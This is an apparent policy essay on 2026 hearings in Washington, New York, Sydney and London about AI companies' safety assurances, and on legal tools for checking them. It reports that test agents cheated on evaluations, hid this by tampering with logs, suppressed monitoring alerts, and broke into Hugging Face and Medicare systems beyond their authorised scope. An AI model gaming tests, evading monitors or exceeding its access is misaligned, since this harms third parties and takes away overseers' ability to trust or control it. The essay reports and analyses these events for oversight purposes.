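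Altman had also talked to the lawmakers about OpenAI's next model. When reporters asked whether and when the company would release it, he said he wasn't sure and that this was part of what he had come to discuss. He was consulting the government about a release while declining to support a law that would require him to. That was better than consulting no one, but he chose whom to ask, and the public heard only what he and the lawmakers wanted to tell reporters.

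On 9 September Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. This was not necessarily a reversal, because mandatory rules might only require companies to report incidents or submit to tests whose results they could ignore, without anyone having to approve a model. Five days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical of the talks, which they thought risked letting the industry police itself.

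OpenAI also said in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems can do better. That is probably true of biological weapons, on which few states have much expertise. But the federal testing framework that OpenAI pointed to was still being prepared, and OpenAI described it as covering only cyber capabilities.

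*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the House Democrats who wrote to the two companies in August had called for hearings. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the Senate was investigating OpenAI after a letter from Senator Hawley. On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents in a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. He said he had invited Altman, who declined.

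The witnesses Liu names were Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, a law professor and an executive from an industrial security firm. The official witness list for the Senate Banking Committee's June hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), has three people from policy institutes and a lawyer for a trade association. Press coverage mentions no frontier developer testifying at a congressional hearing between the start of September and mid-October, though a minor hearing could have gone unreported.

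Altman may have had legal reasons to stay away. The day before the hearing, a campaign group sued OpenAI in California over Hugging Face, asking the court to bar the company's agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit meritless, but anything Altman said to the subcommittee might have helped the plaintiffs.

In his absence, Painter described the break-in. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days hiding it, trying to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. The previous year, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found that its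 reasoning was partly not in English, and they did not fully understand it. If an OpenAI witness had been there, senators could have asked what the company was doing about either problem.

The argument about China from 2025 came up again. Senator Joni Ernst said that if America paused, China would not. Gallego doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents loose in its own economy, an objection nobody had raised with Altman in May 2025.

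### New York: no figure for catastrophe

The New York City Council had more success than the Senate in getting the companies to attend. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come on 5 October only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, Ya Libnan reported. Meta had already accepted. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the city began legal action.

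Under oath, the four witnesses mostly described their companies' processes. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said its evaluations involved third parties and the American and British governments. She said OpenAI had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026). Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had been working for four years to quantify risks, including biological and cyber ones. Shane Cahill of Meta described a safety system with several layers, and Alice Friend said Google used specific frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities. Dwyer's claim about delays is the easiest to check, since OpenAI can name the models and dates, while Cahill's is the hardest because it could describe any company with more than one precaution.

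Dwyer made a much stronger claim when Menin asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. She said she didn't know the figure but that "we should not train models" without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control, KSAT reported. This standard applies before training, whereas most company promises concern release. It is hard to reconcile with the previous four months, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and one had got into Medicare's statistics without OpenAI noticing for at least six weeks. Either OpenAI had made such a case for those models and been wrong, or it had not made one. Dwyer may have meant the standard as a rule for the future.

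Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that the percentage didn't matter and the commitment to safety did. She had a point, since an invented number would have been no use to the Council. But she had also said that a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, and OpenAI was still building more capable models. A company that takes that limit seriously has to believe its own risk is below 1%, and it can't believe that without some idea of the figure. Amodei used a different defence in 2023, that careful developers at the frontier make the world safer than it would be without them. That also requires an estimate, because it compares two risks.

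One witness, Jacob Coxon, did offer a rough probability. Coxon, the former Anthropic engineer whose resignation in September had set off much of the public alarm, thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path, and said this could end in extinction. He had worked at two of the developers, but his estimate was a judgement and he showed no calculation for it. Friend's objection that the science cannot support precise probabilities applies to him as much as to the companies.

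None of the named company witnesses at the October hearings was a chief executive, and most worked on policy. That mattered in New York, where councillors asked about decisions made by top executives. The day before that hearing, Politico had published a comment by Altman that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Menin asked why the public should accept that. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit.

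The Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision and did not know if that was the reason. She also said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. As head of policy development and operations, she may well have been telling the truth on both points, but the Council needed to ask whoever fired the researchers to learn why.

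Menin also failed to get a direct answer about who is liable when an AI model causes death or serious financial harm. Friend said that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". His answer works for a fraudster who uses a chatbot but badly for Hugging Face, because criminal laws traditionally require proof that a person intended the crime, as the law professor Paul Ohm had told the Senate five days earlier. Ohm wanted Congress to consider strict liability, which does not depend on fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

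Dwyer conceded that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough, and said that OpenAI supported regulation of frontier models. Six days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that, according to NDTV Profit, committed them to internal controls. Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and said that state and local governments had a role. Friend wanted a comprehensive federal framework, which might leave the Council with little to decide.

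The Council was considering ten bills, according to CBS News. One would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, which is close to what Altman had asked Congress to reject in June. The companies were open to some of the Council's suggestions, but it is unclear from the press reports whether any company supported third-party approval.

### Sydney: an apology for Medicare

The hearing in Sydney on 6 October was mainly about OpenAI's past conduct. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, began by apologising. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI did not notify the Australian government of the Medicare breach until 10 September, when it wrote to a publicly available email address. That was twelve weeks after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it.

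Kwon called the response "not good enough". He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical problem to raise with technical counterparts. He said he had learnt that it is better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

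That last admission is partly to OpenAI's credit, since the company could have kept the intrusion quiet. It also means that the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may depend on the agent's developer to learn about it. The public list of incidents includes only those that someone has noticed and disclosed.

Kwon gave the committee several assurances about what OpenAI had changed:

- OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, and an alarm went off if one used the internet in a way it was not meant to.
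- It would notify affected parties immediately. It had recently warned the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC.
- It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 to look for other breaches.
- The share of its computing power that went into improving alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage".

The alarm should let OpenAI react sooner, but by itself it does not keep an agent out of anyone's system. Unlike some other kinds of monitoring, watching a model's connections does not require understanding its reasoning, which Hobbhahn had said was becoming unreadable.

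OpenAI had said the week before that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search around 50 petabytes of data, Information Age reported. Its AI models do much of the work because no team of people could read that much. But the review can find only what the records contain, and Painter had told the Senate that the agents at Hugging Face tried to interfere with logs.

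The figure for alignment can be compared with the 20% pledge that Kwon had written to senators about in 2024. "Low double-digit" would normally mean between 10% and 15%. The lower figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because Kwon was now talking about alignment alone, and about a share of far more computing power than OpenAI had in 2023. But if the share had "substantially increased" to that level, it must have been well below it until recently, and outsiders had no records to check the figure against.

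Speaking by video link, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He added that Anthropic would have told the government about such a breach within days. But OpenAI also knew of no Australian breach until it looked in August, so the reliability of Orr's assurance depends on how good Anthropic's search was.

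Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. This was sensible advice, since other people will attack them on purpose, but it was awkward coming from the company whose agent had just entered Medicare. He said agents could be "used in an accidental way", and that this had happened here. OpenAI's own term for such incidents, misalignment, describes the failure better, because nobody had used the agent to enter Medicare.

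Both companies said they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which the Australian government was considering. Kwon said a requirement would set clear expectations, and admitted that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary actions. Such a rule would probably have shortened the twelve weeks, but it would not have kept the agent out of Medicare. Both companies also told the committee in writing that Australia would have to change its copyright laws to encourage local data centres and model training.

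The Straits Times said Kwon's seniority signalled that OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but that Altman would have attracted far more coverage. Before testifying, Kwon read a statement to waiting journalists and took no questions.

### London: former employees first

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 22 September. It asked ten questions on subjects including compulsory safety tests and the personal liability of executives who approve a release, according to Infobae. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that the MPs also wanted to know whether the companies would accept a requirement to report deceptive behaviour by AI systems and any loss of human control.

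On 13 October, the committee spent its first hour hearing from Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes former OpenAI and Anthropic staff saying they had left over safety concerns, and MPs putting their evidence directly to the companies. In the US Senate, company leaders testified in 2023 and the insiders more than a year later, so senators could not ask one group about the other's claims in the same session.

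According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the committee's later report, the former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to stay silent. Saunders had made similar complaints in 2024.

Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic told the MPs that his company's processes were "rigorous" and that it was learning a lot about how people used its models. He said the immediate risk was in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's model Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, according to LBC. Finding such flaws can help both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can exploit them. He also thought models could cause real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. In 2023, Amodei had forecast that danger for 2025 or 2026.

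The MPs asked what the companies would do if the British intelligence services or the AI Security Institute warned them about a model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported their answers. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate immediately and could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model.

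Anthropic would presumably decide what counts as convincing, and Duff Gordon's answer was about what OpenAI could do. Both men added that their companies don't always control a model when another company hosts it. So the "kill switch" New York politicians were discussing might not work on every copy, even if the developer cooperated fully.

At the same session, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, confirmed that it could not stop a company from releasing a model even if it thought the model dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the UK Cabinet Office, accepted that the whole arrangement was voluntary for now.

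The four companies disagreed about changing that:

- Booth-Smith said the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough.
- Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, beginning with incident reporting, and an international convention.
- Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, asked directly whether he supported a compulsory legal framework, said the company's priority was to work on standards.
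- Rob Sherman of Meta said the UK was not starting from a blank page, because it already had regulators for each sector.

Sherman's view had changed little since February, when, according to Computer Weekly, he told another parliamentary committee that Britain's strategy was thoughtful and sensible. Sector regulators can deal with a chatbot that gives bad medical or financial advice. It is much less clear which of them would be responsible for an agent that escapes from a test on a developer's own computers before any product exists.

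The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the next day that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over rules. He was not a neutral judge of the session, having told Wired that it was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. The testimony supports his claim that the companies differ, but the case against self-regulation rests more on events since June.

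### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Duff Gordon told the MPs that scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was evidence that OpenAI "takes safety really seriously". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the model, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

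OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a launch shortly before it was due, even though rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. In 2023 Altman told the Senate he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop. When it found a fault in alignment, it did stop the release. A company willing to lower its safety standards to compete might have launched the model with a filter in front of it.

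But the facts Duff Gordon presented as proof of caution can also be read as a warning. OpenAI presumably trained its latest model with the best methods it had, and still could not get it to keep to its limits. This is evidence that alignment remains unreliable on existing models, whereas OpenAI's 2023 admission was about a superintelligence that did not yet exist.

Cancelling a release also protects only the people who would have used the model. It does not protect outsiders if the model keeps running inside the company, and the model that got into Medicare's statistics was unreleased and under evaluation. Under the standard that Dwyer set out in New York, OpenAI would have needed an extremely strong case that it could control GPT-6.1 Astra before training it. She could answer that a badly aligned model may still be under control if monitoring and network barriers hold, but they had not held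 in June or July.

It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved the model under less scrutiny. It did so while the Senate was investigating it, and around the time that Australia's prime minister revealed the breaches there. The fault may have been serious enough to stop the release anyway. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the threshold and announced the result, so MPs could not compare GPT-6.1 Astra with the models it did release. Duff Gordon said OpenAI had scrapped the release, but Reuters had reported only that it was "shelved". If the model comes back after more training, MPs will need the test results from before and after that training to know what has changed.

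### What the companies meant by binding rules

Press reports are the main source for all three hearings, and journalists tend to quote the most striking answers, so the table may miss some careful or dull ones.

| Hearing | What the companies assured | What they admitted | Who wanted binding rules | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 5 October | OpenAI will not release models it considers unsafe; all four companies test or have safeguards | None could put a figure on catastrophic risk; OpenAI accepted that self-regulation is not enough | OpenAI for frontier models; Anthropic for "smart regulation"; Google for a federal framework; Meta's position unclear | KSAT, ABC Color, Ya Libnan |
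| Sydney, 6 October | OpenAI has real-time monitoring and will notify victims at once; Anthropic found no Australian breaches | OpenAI's response to the Medicare breach was "not good enough" | OpenAI and Anthropic, for incident reporting | Information Age, KBC |
| London, 13 October | Anthropic thinks its deployed models are safe; OpenAI cancelled a release over safety | Developers cannot always withdraw models that others host; AI might help people make biological weapons | Anthropic and, in part, OpenAI; Google DeepMind and Meta did not back them | Infobae, LBC, TVN24 |

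The two companies that asked the MPs for mandatory rules were also the two that had disclosed break-ins by their agents. Perhaps the incidents persuaded them that voluntary measures don't work. They also had the most trust to win back, and a law would bind competitors that had not made the same promises. The companies could have had all of these motives, and none is a reason to reject the rules.

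OpenAI and Anthropic supported incident reporting more clearly than any other rule, and it is among the easiest for a developer to follow. It would give governments a much better idea of how often agents break their limits. But developers would report incidents only after they happened, and would still decide for themselves whether to train or release a model. In the press accounts of the three hearings, no company witness asked for the agency Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023, which could refuse or revoke a developer's licence.

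## What can a legislature do about an assurance it cannot check?

Without an agency that can refuse a licence, legislators depend heavily on what company witnesses choose to tell them. Lying to Congress can lead to prison, but the law against it covers few of the assurances companies have given since 2023.

### When a false assurance is a crime

The two most relevant federal crimes are perjury and making false statements. Witnesses commit perjury if they say something material under oath that they do not believe to be true. The false-statements law, Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, doesn't require an oath, so it can also cover letters and written answers. But for most statements to Congress, it applies only to investigations and reviews that a committee has authorised, which may not include a general hearing about possible legislation. The maximum sentence for either crime is normally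 five years.

Prosecutors have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false and that it was material, meaning that it could have influenced the legislators' work. A chief executive who repeats a wrong figure from his staff in good faith commits no crime, however badly it misleads the committee. Congress can't bring charges for either offence itself, so it has to refer the case to the Justice Department.

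A true statement can also mislead, and the Supreme Court addressed this in Bronston v. United States (1973). Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A lawyer for its creditors asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston answered that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also held a personal Swiss account for nearly five years. The court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it implies something false, and that the questioner has to notice an evasive answer and press for a better one. Senators who have seven minutes each to question a witness often don't do this.

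Leaving something out is even harder to punish. The false-statements law also covers concealment, but courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the person had a legal duty to disclose the concealed fact. Altman had no obvious duty to tell the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI lacked a method for controlling a superintelligence, since nobody asked him.

A witness can in principle commit perjury by stating an opinion or forecast he doesn't believe. Proving it takes evidence such as a private message in which he said the opposite. The table applies this to each kind of claim that company witnesses make. State law would govern Dwyer's testimony in New York. Nothing public suggests that any of these witnesses committed a crime.

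| Kind of claim | Example | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | GPT-4 refuses over 99% of disallowed requests (Altman) | He knew that the test result was lower, or that there was no such test |
| Company process | "Independent audits" before any new system (Altman) | He knew that nobody outside had done anything the words could fairly describe |
| State of the science | Uncontrollable general AI is science fiction (Dally) | He privately believed the opposite |
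| Promise | OpenAI will not release models it considers unsafe (Dwyer) | She knew at the time that the company did not intend to keep it |
| Admission of ignorance | "I don't know" the risk of a catastrophe (Dwyer) | She knew of an internal estimate |

Claims about process are the easiest to disprove because they involve dates, names and documents. In 2018 Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty to making false statements to Congress, including about when a property project in Moscow had ended. Prosecutors could compare his written statement with his emails. Altman's reference to audits would be much harder to prosecute, since even Toner told the Senate that such a description could be accurate.

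Suppose a chief executive tells a committee, "We have strict security controls," and then, "We will be able to mitigate the risks." The first statement, unlike the second, is about the present, so documents can help check it. But "strict" has no agreed meaning, so the statement is literally true if the company has some demanding rules, even if its software doesn't enforce them. A senator could ask instead whether any engineer could have copied the company's best model in the past year without a second person's approval. If the witness says no, and an email shows that his security chief had told him the opposite, prosecutors would have a case.

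The second sentence doesn't specify which risks the company will mitigate, by when or how well. Even a disaster would show only that the speaker had been wrong. A senator would gain little by asking him for a more careful forecast, but could ask which method he is relying on, which models the company has tried it on and what happened. Those questions are about past events, so a false answer is easier to prove.

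### Letters, subpoenas and the order of witnesses

The easiest way to get more exact answers is to send questions for the record after a hearing. But a vague answer, like the one Senator Kennedy got about tests in 2023, is useful only if somebody notices that it is vague and asks again. By the time the committee publishes the answers, most senators have moved on to another subject.

Legislators can also demand documents, as Senator Hawley did after the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September 2026 he sent Altman a letter with 16 questions, to be answered by 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), he asked for a timeline with exact times, the identity of every model involved, and the reasons for continuing the tests after earlier signs of trouble. He also asked for source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements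 governing the work of OpenAI's outside investigators.

Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests go on. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI said it did not understand the implications at the time. It rebuilt the affected service and resumed the cybersecurity tests in July, and the agents soon had the message board running again.

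Hawley therefore needed to know who saw the warnings and how they interpreted them. The outside investigators couldn't tell him, because they had not examined how OpenAI handled the incident or when it learnt what the agents were doing. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI, mainly studying the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. Hawley complained that they could not query the model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it.

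There is no public sign that OpenAI answered the 16 questions. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI may have replied to Hawley in private, but the public can't compare a private reply with the report, which he had already called incomplete.

A company can reply to a legislator and still disclose very little. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent OpenAI questions on 10 August and received a reply on 31 August, which Casar (2026) called insufficient in a follow-up letter. He wrote that OpenAI had referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and reports by other organisations, but had not released the agents' logs. It had also not told him how often its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether staff had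 disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as some reports claimed. Casar added that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the tests continued both times.

Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley and asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment (Blumenthal, 2026). He also asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests, and whether it had rejected any recommendation from its safety and security committee. The last question is a good one because Altman had cited the committee to senators as evidence of oversight, and a yes or no answer would show more about its influence than a description of its duties.

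A company can ignore letters like these because they are requests. But Hawley had opened a formal investigation, so a knowingly false answer could be a crime even without an oath. That would have given OpenAI's lawyers good reason to check every sentence of a reply, or to advise against sending one.

To compel an answer, a Senate committee has to issue a subpoena, which under its rules usually requires a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. If the company refuses to comply, the Senate can ask a court to enforce the subpoena or refer the refusal to the Justice Department as contempt of Congress. Either can take months. Members of the minority, such as Casar and Blumenthal, cannot issue a subpoena on their own.

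California's experience shows that a subpoena can also produce disappointing results. Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

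Even so, Bonta obtained a figure that Casar had not. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Unlike the phrase "an extensive investigation," the figure gives legislators something to ask about at the next hearing.

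Committees can also hear from critics before company witnesses, as MPs did in London in October 2026. Bronston leaves it to the questioner to pin down a misleading answer, and a former employee can help by explaining which words to distrust. A committee that knows staff chose release dates before deciding on safety tests can ask when they made each decision. Hearing critics first adds no expense, but company witnesses can prepare for the criticism if they know who is speaking before them. It also works only if the company attends, and Altman declined to attend Hawley's hearing.

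### Laws that make the claims checkable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with several weaknesses of perjury law. It bars developers of frontier models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

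A literally true statement can still be misleading, so Bronston's answer would not have been safe under a rule like this. The law exempts statements made in good faith only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances. So an executive who sincerely repeats a claim that his company should have checked could still cause a violation.

The framework also makes the claims more precise, because it has to describe how the company protects unreleased models from theft. When an executive says the company has strict security controls, investigators can compare that claim with the published controls and ask whether the company used them. The framework helps much less with a forecast that the company will be able to mitigate the risks, unless the company's own documents show that the forecast was unreasonable when the executive made it.

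The rule has two large limits. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a misleading statement about an ordinary break-in may fall outside that definition. Companies would probably also argue that the constitutional right to petition the government protects what they tell legislators. The rule is likely to be most useful against published frameworks and reports, which legislators can quote back to a witness.

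The definition may help explain why Bonta's suit rests on two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran "under strict control and with constant oversight". It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

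This resembles the claim about strict security controls, and the state has less to prove than a perjury prosecutor would. Under California's unfair competition law, it can win by showing that the public was likely to be deceived, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change how OpenAI works. No court has ruled on the claims. In a similar lawsuit over a product claim, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

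Illinois has gone further than California by requiring independent audits. Under California's SB 53, a developer must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. Audits would be most valuable for checking claims about process, since an auditor can look at test reports and approvals that a legislator never sees. Their value depends heavily on access. In the METR review, OpenAI gave the researchers six days and a limited set of records, though it wasn't legally required to let them in. If a law lets the company set the scope of an audit, the auditors may get little more.

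In Congress, similar ideas are still proposals. In the summer of 2026, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to a news report posted by Representative Lieu's office. Accreditation would help because an auditor who depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to criticise it, a problem METR avoided in its review by refusing payment. Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would also require independent audits.

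The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a substantial danger to the public even if it breaks no law, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove that protection. In 2024, Blumenthal had agreed with the insiders that existing law might not cover such employees (Luskin 2024, *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*). SB 53 already protects some employees in California, but mainly those whose work concerns the most serious safety risks, so it may not cover an engineer who happens to notice a disconnected alarm.

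The most active federal negotiations in September 2026 were in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI wanted a national law with testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Independent assessments could make OpenAI's claims checkable, depending on who chose the assessors and whether they could publish their findings. Anthropic was among the sceptics. Gold and Wu reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "partnership" with the companies.

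Hawley wanted to make companies pay for harm instead. He proposed liability for developers who recklessly design agents and users who recklessly deploy them, and rejected proposals that would let companies help write the rules or exempt them from competition law (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Liability would give a company a reason to find out whether its assurances were true, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal documents, but senators still couldn't use liability to check an assurance in advance. Hawley's hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). None of these federal proposals had become law when California sued in mid-November.

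### The Commons committee's answer

British MPs have less power over a witness who misleads them. Select committees rarely put witnesses under oath. Misleading a committee is a contempt of Parliament, but the Commons can do little to punish it beyond a public reprimand. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which questioned four companies in October, looked for a way to check the companies' claims.

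In its November report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, the committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards. One was that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. The committee also listed the lack of legal powers to access models, of mandatory incident reports, and of definitions of unacceptable harm, according to SCL, the website of the Society for Computers & Law. The missing definitions matter for verification because an inspector cannot confirm that a model is "safe" without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

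The MPs recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent verification of a safety claim, pause dangerous training or testing, and block a release. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence, and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce that decision.

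This is closer to the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 than anything the companies asked for in October. It would also cover testing inside a company, where the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents began. The government doesn't have to accept the recommendation, and ministers normally take about two months to reply to such reports.

### Cost, secrecy, weak tests and cautious witnesses

Small developers could find audits and record-keeping hard to afford. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. For a company like OpenAI, which was already paying for a vast search of its own records, an audit would be a modest expense. A shortage of competent auditors may be a bigger problem. METR and Redwood are small organisations, and a law that required dozens of audits a year could leave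 many of them to firms that can complete the forms but lack the skill to do a proper audit.

Companies also have real secrets to protect. The logs that Hawley and Casar requested probably contain working methods for breaking into computers, and publishing them could help criminals. Source code is valuable to competitors. A regulator or a committee's expert staff could read such material in private, but the public would then have to trust them. A sensible compromise would keep the attack methods secret and publish the number of incidents, their dates, and who decided to continue after each warning, since those details would not help an attacker much.

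A more serious objection is that testing is immature. Amodei warned in 2023 that regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp, and an official certificate could make a poor test look convincing. He is still right about claims of alignment. An auditor who can't tell whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test should not certify that it is aligned. But auditors don't need better alignment science to find out whether monitoring was switched on, when an alarm went off, or whether a safety team objected to a release. They could also report that the evidence for a claim about control is too weak, which a legislator would want to know before relying on the claim.

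Finally, penalties may make witnesses less candid. A chief executive who can be sued over a misleading statement will let lawyers write his testimony, or send an employee who can truthfully say he doesn't know the answers. Bonta's evidence in the California case includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had identified. A competitor reading the complaint might decide to publish less.

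Testimony was often vague before these laws existed, so the objection may overstate how much candour would be lost. Still, a law that punishes only misleading statements gives companies a reason to say nothing. Legislators can weaken that incentive by requiring companies to report incidents and test results, so that silence about them is also a violation. They should also keep an exemption like California's for reasonable statements made in good faith, since it protects a witness who says plainly that the company does not know how to control its next model.
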